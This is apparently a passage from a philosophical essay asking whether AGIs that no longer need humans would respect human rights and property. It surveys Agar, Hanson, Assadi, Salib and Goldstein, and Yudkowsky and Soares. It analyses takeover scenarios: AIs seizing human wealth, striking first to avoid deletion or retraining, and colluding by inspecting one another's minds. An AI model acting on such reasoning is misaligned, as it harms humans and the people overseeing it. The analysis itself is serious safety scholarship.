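Peter Vanderschraaf points out that everybody has periods when they cannot contribute, so it can be rational to support people who give nothing back at the time. This reasoning works well among humans, who were all infants once and may all become frail. It gives an AGI less reason to support humans, because an AGI will never be human. Cohen argues in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* (2016) that a contract theory can require decent treatment for many animals and, in some respects, equal standing for all human persons. But he also thinks such a theory may allow some beings more standing than others, and AGIs could be among those with more.

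Charles Mills rejected the claim that people were excluded because they had nothing to offer. In *The Racial Contract* (1997), he argued that the social contract of European philosophy was in practice an agreement among white people to treat one another as persons and everyone else as "subpersons", whose land and labour they could take. Mills called the resulting morality a Herrenvolk ethics. The people it excluded could reason and keep promises, did much of the work, and often fought back. White people needed to believe otherwise, and Mills thought they maintained this belief through a kind of organised ignorance.

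Mills's argument should make us suspicious whenever the strong claim that the weak have nothing to contribute. Buchanan adds that what people can contribute depends partly on how others design the work, as when a workplace with stairs shuts out people who use wheelchairs. AGIs could likewise build an economy too fast for any human to take part in, then say correctly that humans are useless to it. But the exclusion Mills describes rests on false beliefs about the excluded. If humans really could do nothing for AGIs, correcting the AGIs' beliefs would not help.

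### Duties that do not depend on a return

Lister defends a version of reciprocity that is much more favorable to the powerless. He distinguishes people who are unwilling to contribute from people who are unable to. Someone who can contribute but refuses fails to treat others as equals. A severely disabled person who produces nothing shows no such disrespect, so they do not lose their claim to a fair share.

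Lister also thinks that some duties require no reciprocity. If you can easily save a drowning man, you must do it even if he would not do the same for you, and you may not torture a captured torturer for a small benefit. In such cases a life or terrible suffering is at stake, which matters whatever the relationship between the two people. Lister makes only the duty to share the benefits of cooperation fairly conditional on others doing what they can. In the terms used for South Africa, people would have protective rights unconditionally, but their claim to a share of the wealth would depend on their doing what they can.

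Cook prefers to loosen the requirements for joining the agreement. An adult and a small child who put toys back in a box together share a goal, even though the child could not negotiate a contract. Each comes to rely on the other, and this creates duties between them. Humans could easily share goals with AGIs in this sense. But AGIs that no longer needed human help could avoid most of these duties by never starting a joint activity with humans.

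### Why people above a threshold might count equally

Many philosophers base equality on a capacity, which people do not lose when they become powerless. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that we owe justice to anyone who can form a view of their own good and has a sense of justice. He used the idea of a range property to explain why people who have these capacities in different degrees still count equally.

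A range property is one that everything within certain limits has equally. Being inside a circle is an example. In a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0), the point (0.7, 0.7) is only just inside, since 0.7² + 0.7² is 0.98 and the limit is 1, but it is inside as fully as the centre is. In the same way, a person with a modest sense of justice is as much a moral person as a saint. Rawls set the minimum for moral personhood low, and Lister notes that Rawls treated the capacities it requires as sufficient for being owed justice and not as necessary.

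It is hard to say why we should look at the range when we can also see the differences within it. *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?* (Arneson, 1999) observes that almost everyone today affirms that all humans have equal basic moral status. But if reasoning is what gives people their worth, it is not obvious why better reasoners don't have more worth. The philosopher Hastings Rashdall drew a conclusion of this kind in 1907, when he wrote that the well-being, and perhaps the existence, of countless Chinese and Black people would have to be sacrificed so that a much smaller number of white people could live a higher life.

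Jeremy Waldron treats Rashdall as the opponent he must answer in *One Another's Equals* (2017), his defence of basic human equality. He argues that a range property is not arbitrary if we can say what the range is for. In an earlier book he found an example in John Locke, who thought that anyone able to form abstract ideas could work out that God exists and has given them duties. On this view, a cleverer person understands more theology but is no more answerable to God. Waldron's later account adds other capacities, including love and the ability to direct one's own life. Each person, however brilliant, uses these capacities to lead one whole life.

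This would suit humans if AGIs accepted it, because no AGI could make a human's life any less the human's own. But Waldron also defends a large step up in worth from other animals to humans, and anyone who accepts that has to explain why there could not be another step up from humans to AGIs.

### Could a higher threshold leave humans below it?

Philosophers have argued since 2009 about whether some beings could have a higher moral status than persons, mostly while discussing drugs, genetic changes and implants that might make people far more intelligent. They call such beings "post-persons" and everyone else "mere persons". Buchanan doubts that there could be post-persons. Agar (2012) reports in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that, for Buchanan, once someone can reason about what to do and answer to others for it, reasoning better does not raise their status. Buchanan admits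 that our failure to imagine a higher threshold does not prove it impossible, but he finds the idea unconvincing until somebody describes one.

Persons are also supposed to be inviolable already, which seems to rule out any higher moral status. Jeff McMahan replied that inviolability comes in degrees. Most people would allow the sacrifice of a few workers at a nuclear plant to save a whole town, so there must be some number of lives that would justify killing one innocent person. The number needed to justify killing a post-person might be higher.

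Agar thinks higher statuses probably exist. He borrows a distinction from Thomas Douglas between strong thresholds, above which no improvement makes any difference, and weak ones, above which only a large improvement does. A language school uses weak thresholds to sort students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Some intermediate students know more than others and still belong in the same class, but a student who knows far more belongs in the advanced class. In the same way, all humans might be equals despite their differences without being the equals of much greater minds.

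Agar uses a comparison with mathematics to explain why we can't describe the higher status. To understand Gödel's incompleteness theorem properly, someone must be able to produce the main steps of the proof. If post-persons owe their status to a kind of reasoning, anyone who fully understood that reasoning could do it, and would be a post-person too. So Agar thinks mere persons should defer to much more intelligent beings about whether a higher status exists, provided those beings are sincere. He predicts that they would conclude it does, because we already know of three levels (rocks, sentient animals and persons) and there is unlimited room for improvement above the third.

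Agar acknowledges that three cases are few for such a prediction. The steps between them also differ from the one he wants to add, because each brings a wholly new capacity. Animals can feel, unlike rocks, and persons can answer for their conduct, unlike sheep. Agar needs another such capacity, and a mere increase in reasoning ability might not bring one.

Deferring to the post-persons is also risky, because they would be judging a question in which they have a stake. Alexander Stephens also thought that nature had settled the ranking he benefited from, and scientific writers agreed with him. People can be sincere and still have this bias. And if Agar is right that humans could not understand the criteria for higher status, humans could never tell an honest claim from a pretext.

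Agar nevertheless concludes that creating post-persons would be wrong, because of what they could justly do to the rest of us. We do not allow lethal medical experiments on people, however large the benefits, but we allow them on monkeys. If people are protected only because nobody ranks above them, they would lose that protection once post-persons existed. Post-persons might then run such experiments on humans to cure their own diseases. Agar assumes throughout that they would treat humans exactly as humans deserved.

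*Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*, a commentary published alongside Douglas's piece, replies that beings with much better morals than ours would not exploit us and would understand our attachment to running our own lives. But this does not answer Agar's fear that sacrificing humans might not be wrong.

Douglas (2012) makes a better objection in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*. Agar infers that humans would be worse off among post-persons because monkeys are worse off among humans. But humans often mistreat monkeys, while Agar's post-persons never mistreat anyone. The right comparison is with a world in which humans treated animals only as morality allows, and animals might do quite well there. The rest of Agar's case is open to the same doubt, since readers who think lethal experiments on monkeys are wrong have no reason to accept that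 a higher status would permit experiments on humans.

Douglas is less reassuring about whether to create post-persons. He asks us to imagine a world of animals without people, and an observer who can add people but would leave the animals somewhat worse off by doing so. Adding them might well be permissible, because their lives would be good in themselves. By the same reasoning, creating post-persons could be right even if it left humans worse off. He adds that humans might become post-persons themselves, which would protect those who did but not those who remained human.

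David DeGrazia's "Interests Model", which Douglas discusses in the earlier commentary, starts from sentience rather than a threshold of reasoning. AGIs that accepted it would not need to put humans in a lower class, but they might still think their own interests were greater. If the AGIs felt nothing, they would have no such interests, and humans would come first.

### What AGIs would owe humans on each view

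The practical differences between these views are clearest if we assume that humans are powerless and that AGIs sincerely accept a view and act on it. The philosophers did not work out most of these consequences.

| What AGIs accept | Protective rights | Property rights | Political rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual advantage (Gauthier) | None once humans can neither help nor do damage | None | None |
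| Humanity without justice (Hume) | Kind treatment, but no right to it | None | None |
| Reciprocity from those who are able (Lister) | Yes, unconditionally | A fair share if humans do what they can | Probably |
| A single threshold that humans pass (Buchanan) | Yes | Yes, on the same terms as AGIs | Probably |
| A higher status for AGIs (Agar) | Yes, unless AGIs stand to gain a great deal | Weak | Unlikely |
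| Interests (DeGrazia) | Strong, unless larger interests outweigh them | Only where it serves human interests | Only where it serves human interests |

AGIs that accepted justice as mutual advantage could be scrupulously fair to one another and, by that theory, owe humans nothing, even if they had no prejudice against humans and understood them correctly. They would have no reason to offer humans even the quasi-rights of an Athenian slave, which depended on what suited the citizens.

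Humans might not have political rights even if AGIs regarded them as equals. Adults think children have equal worth but still don't let them vote. Even if every human could vote, AGIs that could copy themselves might soon outnumber human voters by thousands to one.

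## Would a law kept among AGIs also protect humans?

AGIs that owed humans nothing might still leave them alone out of self-interest. If AGIs own things and make contracts, they will want a law that protects property and contracts, and robbing humans might weaken that law for everyone. The economist Robin Hanson has argued along these lines since 1994, and others have built theories of property and trade on similar ideas. If this is right, AGIs would have a reason to extend their own protections to humans who cannot enforce them, a reason that the in-group in a Herrenvolk democracy lacks.

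### Fear of being next

In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson (2009) quotes his 1994 essay on uploads (computer copies of human brains), in which he asked why short people do not rise up tonight and kill all the tall ones. They might well win if they acted together, but blond people might be killed next week, and nobody could be sure where the killing would end. Short people also have tall friends. Hanson thought violence was more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners.

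He then asked why working people do not enslave or kill retirees and take what they own. The plot would take a lot of effort to organise, so the victims would need to own enough to make it worthwhile. Each success would make the next plot easier, so everyone who joined would have to fear becoming a later target. Retirees also have ties throughout society, so they would hear of the plan early and could retaliate or suggest a different victim. Hanson concluded that robots would have no more reason to exterminate humans than people now have to exterminate everyone over 100, but only if the robots are well integrated into society, gain power gradually and respect the shared law at every step.

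Retirees are also safer than humans would be among AGIs, because the people who might rob retirees expect to grow old, while no AGI expects to become human. Majorities have also robbed and killed minorities many times, so the fear of being next does not always stop them.

Some of the things that keep law stable would work for agents of any kind. For example, someone who wants to rob a minority must first recruit a majority, and every person they approach may report them. But other things that keep law stable may be specific to humans. Compassion would stop most people from robbing the left-handed even if they were certain to get away with it, and many people obey rules because everyone around them does. AGIs might have no such compassion, and nobody knows whether they would be more or less conformist than people.

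These influences are hard to separate in human societies, because even people without compassion live among others who have it. The most useful cases are groups that most people dislike, such as criminals and hated minorities. They generally fare worse than others under the law but often keep some of its protection. The number of powerful agents also matters. Three AGIs that together held as much power as everybody else could plot much more easily than millions of people could.

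### Property as a point of agreement

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi (2026) relies less on friendship and integration than Hanson does. He works at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories. He treats the security of property as a focal point, an arrangement that people settle on because each expects the others to. Drivers in Britain keep to the left for this reason, whether or not they like each other.

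If some AIs seized human property, every other AI would become less sure of keeping its own. AIs that expected more seizures would work and invest less, which would leave less for anyone to buy. Assadi therefore thinks AIs might respect human property even if human labour were worthless and humans lived entirely on rent and dividends.

Assadi's main example of a society that gave up secure property is Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, took peasants' crops and tried to abolish money. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a 2026 podcast interview, he says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. A civil war caused some of the decline. The Bolsheviks also took property from the people whose work they depended on, whereas AGIs could rob humans without taking property from any AGI that did useful work.

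Assadi thinks property rights come from the need to coordinate, which AIs would share, and not from human instinct. Among hunter-gatherers, a skilled hunter who refused to share his kills could face ridicule, exile or even murder, yet people with much the same instincts now tolerate billionaires. The need to coordinate is a good reason to expect AGIs to want some system of property, but a weaker reason to expect them to let the present owners keep what they own.

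Assadi considers three other systems the AIs might choose. In the first, one AI owns everything, because it has improved itself so quickly that nobody else matters. Whether this could happen depends partly on *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of total research effort. If *r* is above 1, progress can keep accelerating even without more computer chips. Assadi thinks *r* is about as likely as not to have been above 1 in recent AI research, though he calls the estimates extremely noisy. He expects progress to be harder when AIs cannot add chips or collect new data from outside, so he gives such a runaway a 5 to 10 per cent chance.

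He expects AIs to join the economy gradually instead, because they are much better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Some of his examples of what AIs could not do in January 2026, such as booking a flight, are probably already out of date. But his argument only requires the transition to last long enough for AIs to acquire property under human law and come to depend on it.

In the second system, only agents with superhuman coordination skills have property rights. Assadi replies that even perfectly rational agents can fail to agree, because they hide their strengths from one another or cannot bind their future selves. Two AIs might build a third to enforce a treaty, but one of them could hide a back door in it. He also points out that Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on the beach, although the man could not understand Amazon's contracts or software. But police and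 courts stronger than Amazon protect the seller, and he would be less safe if Amazon and its peers wrote the law and commanded the police.

The third system gives property rights to AIs simply because they are AIs. This is the closest to a Herrenvolk democracy, since no human could qualify, whatever their skills or conduct. Assadi thinks this system is unlikely, because most natural divisions between groups never lead to war, and AIs might form coalitions with humans or split among themselves.

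### Honest with one another, thieves to humans

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, doubt that there will be a society of competing AIs. Even if there is one, they see no contradiction in AIs respecting one another's property while taking everything from humans. When a farmer collects eggs from his hens, his neighbours don't conclude that he will steal their property. Likewise, an AI that watched another AI rob humans could still be confident that its own possessions were safe.

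Herrenvolk democracies maintained this kind of double standard for generations. New Zealand's settlers, for example, confiscated Māori land while still buying and selling land among themselves. But insiders can be wrong to assume that harsh rule will stay confined to outsiders. White South Africans lost civil liberties to laws aimed at African protest, and the pastor Martin Niemöller, whom Assadi cites, supported Hitler until the regime turned on members of his own congregation.

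AGIs might be better than humans at knowing how another AGI would behave. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to check, or jointly build an AI that both sides trust. Humans could not take part, because they could not tell an honest design from one made to cheat them. Inspection would remove the uncertainty that protects humans in Assadi's argument, since an AGI could confirm that another would rob humans but never AGIs. Assadi answers that neural networks are opaque even to themselves. AGIs might solve that problem, but they would also have to be sure that a mind they had checked would stay honest after its next upgrade.

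In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan asks why AIs would not divide the world into the useful and the useless. Assadi replies that an AI useful now will later become obsolete. Suppose weak, middling and strong AIs all work and save. If the strong ones seize human property because humans no longer produce anything, the weak ones will see what is likely to happen to them when better models appear. Any AI that expects to outlive its usefulness therefore has a reason to oppose taking property from owners who are no longer useful.

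Filan then imagines AIs that will never become obsolete and do 60 per cent of the work, while weaker AIs do the rest. Assadi thinks the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages if the strong ones robbed humans. Filan answers that the strong AIs could kill them and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, an advantage that human conquerors never had. Assadi suggests that the weaker AIs might destroy those computers first. He adds that small AIs may always be cheaper for simple jobs, so strong AIs that killed the weaker ones would just have to replace them with more small AIs.

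AGIs' fear of becoming obsolete protects humans only if AGIs would decide whose savings to take based on usefulness. They could instead agree that no AI ever loses its savings, however outdated it becomes, and leave humans out of the agreement. For decades, white South Africans provided for their own old age while paying African pensioners less.

The treatment of animals is a difficult case for both sides. Assadi borrows an argument from the researcher Katja Grace, who thinks people don't trade with ants mainly because the two can't communicate. If ants could understand an offer, people could hire them to clean the insides of pipes. Humans can understand an offer from an AI, but the AI might have little use for any work humans could do.

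Filan objects that a pig seems to grasp that it does not want to die, and people kill it anyway. He observes that even among people who work on AI risk, most are not vegetarians, so expecting stronger minds to arrive has not made most of them careful about the example they set. Assadi replies that animals do not observe a rule against killing either, and that few people have ever thought about how AIs might judge them. He says he may reconsider his own diet.

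### When taking would pay

An example with invented numbers shows how these arguments combine. Suppose humans own a share *h* of all wealth and AGIs own the rest. The AGIs can seize the human share and divide it in proportion to what each already owns. The precedent then spreads with probability *q*, and if it does, each AGI loses a fraction *d* of its enlarged holdings. Each AGI also loses a fraction *c* to the conflict with humans.

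Take an AGI that owns a fraction *s* of all AGI wealth. If it leaves humans alone, it has *s*(1 − *h*). If the AGIs seize human wealth, it can expect *s*(1 − *qd* − *c*). Taking therefore pays when

*h* > *qd* + *c*.

| Situation | *h* | *q* | *d* | *c* | *qd* + *c* | Does taking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans own a fifth | 20% | 5% | 50% | 0.5% | 3% | Yes |
| Humans own little | 1% | 5% | 50% | 0.5% | 3% | No |
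| Humans own little, sharp AI–human line | 1% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.55% | Yes |
| Humans own very little, sharp line | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.55% | No |
| Humans own very little, sharp line, almost costless conflict | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.01% | 0.06% | Yes |

In the second row, humans are safe because they have too little to be worth robbing. They would not have to be poor, because if total wealth grew a thousandfold, 1 per cent of it would be ten times everything people own now.

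Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require human residents to obey the mice's decisions. They predict that the humans would soon hold nearly all the power, and they are surely right. But these mice own most of the city, so the example shows the danger to a weaker group that holds a large share of the property. If the mice owned only one barn, the humans might not bother to overturn the law.

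A sharp line between AIs and humans removes most of this protection. If every AGI is confident that only humans will ever lose their property, *q* falls towards zero and humans are protected only by the losses a conflict would cause. Those losses would probably shrink as AGIs became more capable. In these terms, Hanson's advice to mix humans and machines amounts to keeping *q* high.

Humans would also have to go from owning nearly everything to owning a small share. At first, humans would still be strong enough that AGIs would lose a lot by trying to seize their property. The most dangerous time might come later, if AGIs could defeat humans with little loss while humans were still rich.

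The calculation leaves out any concern AGIs might have for humans, and it treats seizing human property as a single collective decision. Filan worries that one AI might start taking human property and set off a chain reaction. If each of 200 AIs independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of starting, the chance that at least one would start is about 63 per cent, and the others would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning but thinks AIs might police one another to protect the system.

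AGIs could also take only part of what humans own, perhaps through a tax, which might frighten other AGIs much less than taking everything would. Assadi expects that some people will lose property in future wars and revolutions, and he distinguishes this from the extermination that others fear.

### Alaska, the Cherokee and Tasmania

Assadi asks why the other 49 states do not seize Alaska. He values the property there at about $1 trillion, excluding federal property. The other states could amend the Constitution to take away Alaskans' rights, and they would easily win a war. He grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks they hold back mainly because a seizure would destroy trust in everybody's property rights.

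The example fits the inequality well because Alaska holds less than 1 per cent of American wealth, and people in any other small state could reasonably fear being next. But Filan points out that his own position is much the same as an Alaskan's, while an AI's would not be the same as a human's.

The United States did take the land of the Cherokee, who are in some ways a closer analogy to humans among AGIs. Thomas Jefferson had wanted Native Americans to adopt modern farming, so that they would need less land and give up the rest in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. The Cherokee did so and set up a government similar to the American one. Andrew Jackson then abandoned Jefferson's policy, and the government forced the Cherokee and other tribes to move west. Assadi blames racism and a failure to keep settlers off Cherokee land. He thinks removal was a mistake even for white Americans, because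 tribes further west learned not to trust them and the wars that followed were worse.

This history seems more worrying for humans than he allows. The Cherokee had treaties, farms, a written constitution and, in 1832, a Supreme Court ruling that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. Georgia began giving Cherokee land to white citizens by lottery that year. White farmers elsewhere had little reason to fear for their land, because everyone could see that it was the Cherokee who were losing theirs. The later wars were costly, but Assadi does not show that they cost more than the land was worth. The case supports Hanson in one respect, since the Cherokee lived in a separate territory under their own government.

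Assadi accepts that colonists in Tasmania may have benefited from seizing everything. Rising seas had cut the island off about 12,000 years before Europeans arrived around 1800, and its people had far simpler technology than the Europeans. Colonists killed many of them and sent most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where most died. Assadi believes humans would be in a better position with AGIs, because the technological gap in Tasmania was exceptionally wide and the two peoples had never shared a system of property.

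He also says that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities. But the colonial government employed George Augustus Robinson to negotiate with the survivors, and he persuaded most of them to leave. The Tasmanians also didn't die out entirely, and women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands have many descendants. Filan expects the gap in ability between AIs and humans to become just as wide eventually. Humans would then have to rely on the shared system of property, but the Cherokee had lived alongside American law for decades before they were forced out.

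Assadi is more convincing when he says that conquerors seldom take everything. The rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands under the British and lost them only in 1948. In the AXRP interview he adds that the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and that the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded the Mongols to tax the Chinese instead of killing them and turning their farms into pasture. These conquerors spared people who could pay taxes or help them govern, but humans whose work had no value could do neither for AGIs.

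### Adding trade

Salib and Goldstein's argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) depends on human work keeping some value, which they expect, but not on AIs fearing one another. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, treat humans as one player and AIs as another, and assume the two players have conflicting goals. Under current law, an AI is its owner's property, so a company can delete or retrain an AI that pursues goals of its own. This gives the AI a reason to attack first, which in turn gives humans a reason to attack before it does.

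| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back, and 1,000 instead of nothing if it attacks. So both attack and end up with 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each.

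Protective rights alone may not solve the problem. If the law stopped humans from deleting AIs but still let them keep AIs working for human ends, both sides would accept an arrangement that gave an obedient AI 1,500 and humans 3,500. But Salib and Goldstein show that this arrangement breaks down if the prize for a one-sided attack is 3,999 instead of 5,000. AIs would need more than 1,000 to prefer obedience, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting AIs to leaving them alone. Together they would need more than 4,000, so there would not be enough for both. AIs would also doubt that humans would keep a promise that cost humans money.

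A contract not to fight would not work either, since no court would survive to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose ordinary contracts, such as trading a vaccine design for computing time. In their model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, and the two can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has 5,001, more than the 5,000 it would get from a successful surprise attack.

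They leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth 99.9 per cent as much as the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, and attacking still yields more. Trade yields more only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per exchange. Very frequent trade might keep the discount that low, but a larger number of exchanges alone would not.

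Even then, war is a stable outcome as well as peace, because either side does better to attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights could help by showing each side that the other intends to trade. They cite some supporting evidence from human conflicts. One study found less violence between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities where the two groups had a history of trade. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace.

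The gains from trade last only while AIs want something from humans. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour pays an accountant $300 to do her taxes. She could do them herself in half an hour, half the time the accountant takes, but she would lose $500 in fees. An AI that was better than humans at everything might hire them for the same reason, if its own time or computing power was valuable enough.

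Whether a law kept among AGIs would also protect humans depends on what the AI is short of. Humans do not need advanced chips to live, so an AI short of chips could let humans maintain its buildings and pay them in electricity. An AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and, as they put it, "let humans starve in the dark". They accept that if human labour loses all value, contract and property rights will no longer keep humans safe.

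In the worked example, AGIs that robbed humans would also lose the value of future trade with them. If that value fell to nothing, humans would again rely on precedent and the losses a conflict would cause. The protection Assadi describes could still hold, but only if there were many AGIs that feared one another.

### Whether to give AIs rights

Assadi agrees with Salib and Goldstein that AIs should be able to own property and make contracts once they are capable enough to have lasting goals. An AI with savings could lose them in a revolt, whereas AIs that can own nothing have no holdings to risk and the most to gain from a seizure, because humans legally own everything. Property rights would also let humans' share of property shrink peacefully as AIs earned and invested.

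Assadi thinks that denying AIs rights would sharpen the line between them and humans and give AIs with different owners, abilities and aims a common grievance. He compares this to slavery and notes that in 1804 Jean-Jacques Dessalines, the ruler of newly independent Haiti, ordered the killing of the remaining French. Hanson had already warned against treating uploads as slaves or taxing them especially heavily. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he recommends that humans and robots live intermingled and settle disputes with each other through the same institutions they use among themselves.

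Salib and Goldstein follow that advice only partly. They would deny AIs the right to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their workings private, because any of these could make AIs too powerful or too hard to predict. They take no firm position on political rights. AIs without a vote might lose their wealth to taxes, but foreign companies can't vote either and usually keep their contract and property rights. These limits may be prudent, but they would make the law distinguish between humans and AIs, and AGIs that later controlled the law could turn that distinction against humans.

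Pope Leo XIV takes the opposing view. On 30 October 2026 he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. If AIs had legal personhood, a company could blame an AI for a disaster and leave the victims to sue an AI with little money. The Pope also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight.

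Salib and Goldstein think the same rights could make AIs accountable, since an AI with money can pay damages and has a reason to avoid fines. Lawmakers could also hold the company liable, which would meet part of the Pope's objection. They would find it harder to reconcile full human oversight with an AI free to refuse work and spend its wages as it liked.

AIs might also use their wealth to buy weapons or influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would make little difference to AIs too weak to be dangerous, or to AIs strong enough to defeat humanity with almost no losses. They expect rights to matter for AIs in between, which would otherwise fight humans. This reply depends on their assumption that conflict is the default. If people could keep such AIs under control, or give them goals compatible with human ones, rights would transfer wealth and power to them for little gain in safety.

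Filan wonders why anyone would pay to build an AI that could keep its own earnings. Assadi answers that companies would have to build AIs that wanted to repay them, which would reward progress in giving AIs the right values. He adds that a company using unwilling AIs puts everyone, not only itself, at risk of a revolt. He says that after Nat Turner's revolt, someone in Virginia's legislature compared slaveholding to keeping tiger farms.

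But Filan points out that a company that could make an AI hand over its wages could probably make it behave well in other ways, so humans would have less need of the protection that property is supposed to give. Assadi replies that later AIs may drift from the values of the first ones. He puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. He attributes much of the remaining risk to the possibility that one AI will outgrow all the others and not need a shared law.

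## Whom human social instincts count as "us", and what AI systems do

Self-interested AGIs would have reason to protect humans only while they gained something from living under the same laws as humans. AGIs that cared about humans wouldn't need that incentive, and designers might be able to make them care by copying the social drives of the human brain. But those drives make people kind mostly to those they see as part of their group, and it takes very little for them to exclude someone.

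### Tajfel's schoolboys

The social psychologist Henri Tajfel, a Polish Jew, lost many relatives and friends between 1939 and 1945. According to Age of the Sage's *minimal group paradigm, experiments, henri tajfel*, his colleague Michael Billig later said that Tajfel's experiments were an attempt to find out how genocide is possible. Tajfel wanted to find the minimum conditions under which members of two groups start treating each other unfairly.

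Tajfel's first subjects were 64 boys aged 14 and 15 from one school in Bristol, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*. The experimenters asked them to guess the number of dots in clusters, then told each boy that he was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator", though they assigned these labels at random. Each boy then sat alone and divided points, worth a little money, between two others. He knew only their code numbers and groups, and he could not give points to himself. If both recipients belonged to the same group, the boys usually split the points about evenly. If the recipients belonged to different groups, most boys gave more to the one from their own.

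A second experiment, with 48 boys, helped to separate the possible motives. The experimenters again split the boys at random, telling each that he preferred the paintings of Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky. In one choice, a boy could give 19 points to a member of his own group and 25 to a member of the other, or 7 and 1, or any of eleven combinations in between. The first option gave the most points to the member of his own group and to the two recipients combined. But the boys leaned towards the second, giving up points for their own group to stay ahead of the other. Du Bois saw something similar in white labourers who accepted low pay along with a higher status than Black workers.

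In *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (Scientific American, 1970), Tajfel concluded that merely dividing people into groups is apparently enough to trigger discrimination. Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues later found that people largely stopped favouring their own group when they knew that nobody in it would be dividing anything for them in return. People may therefore favour their own group partly because they expect it to favour them. If AGIs had the same habit, humans with nothing to give them would be unlikely to benefit from it.

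### Generosity and hostility

The psychologist Marilynn Brewer argued in *The Psychology of Prejudice* (1999) that attachment to one's own group is independent of hostility to others. She concluded from laboratory work and comparisons between cultures that much discrimination consists of treating insiders better, without direct hostility to outsiders. Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Hate Other Groups To Love Your Own* (2007) reports that she also rejects the common belief that a group needs an enemy to hold together.

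Amélie Mummendey and her colleagues found that people in groups like Tajfel's mostly stopped discriminating when they had to divide something unpleasant, such as loud noise, instead of money. So people seem readier to withhold a benefit from outsiders than to harm them. Withholding is enough to kill people who own nothing and whose labour nobody wants, so this would be only some comfort to humans among AGIs. The officials who paid African pensioners less than white ones did not have to hate them. Brewer also thinks favouritism can turn into hatred, for example when one group feels threatened by another or competes with it for power.

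Even if the two attitudes are separate, they may have evolved together. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated people living in small bands over many generations. Each person inherited two traits, being either altruistic or not and either parochial or tolerant. Altruists made themselves worse off to help their bandmates. Parochial people were hostile to outsiders, while tolerant people could benefit from dealing with other bands.

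Altruism and parochialism were each a handicap alone, because altruists did worse than their selfish bandmates and parochial people missed out on trade. But hostility between bands led to wars, and people with both traits took risks to fight for their band. The band with more fighters tended to win and take the losers' territory, so the two traits could spread together. The simulated populations tended to end up either generous and warlike or selfish and peaceful.

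This shows only how parochial altruism could have evolved. The result depends on frequent war among early humans, which archaeologists dispute. Designers who copied human generosity would not have to copy the hostility that may have evolved with it. But if companies or armies kept whichever teams of AGIs won contests against rival teams, they might select for both traits without meaning to.

### Seeing people as less than human

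Nour Kteily, Emile Bruneau and their colleagues (2015) showed Americans the familiar drawing of human evolution, from an ape-like ancestor to an upright modern man, and asked them to place various groups along it. On a 100-point scale, they placed Muslims, on average, more than ten points below Americans. People who gave outsiders low ratings were more willing to support harsh treatment of them.

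Ratings like these could be a result of hostility rather than a cause of it. An older experiment by Albert Bandura and colleagues (1975) is better evidence of cause. Students had to punish a group of strangers with electric shocks, which were in fact fake. Those who overheard someone describe the strangers as animals chose stronger shocks than those who overheard praise or nothing.

The psychologist Paul Bloom and the philosopher Kate Manne doubt that dehumanisation explains most cruelty. They point out that people often humiliate their victims, and only a person can feel humiliated. Athenians puzzled over the same issue when they asked how anyone could commit *hybris* (humiliating abuse) against a slave. Several southern states made it a crime to teach slaves to read, which they would have had no reason to do if they thought slaves couldn't learn. Slaveholders knew that slaves were people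 and enslaved them anyway. AGIs might similarly recognise humans as thinking, feeling beings and still not care what happened to them.

### Two drives that Byrnes would copy

In his 8 July post *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) considers which of these instincts to build into brain-like AGI, hypothetical AI that would learn the way a human brain does. He assumes that someone has already built one, that it lies and doesn't care about people at all, and that its worried programmers have asked him for help. He thinks their best chance is to change its reward function, the part of the program that makes some things feel good or bad to it, as hunger and pain do in humans.

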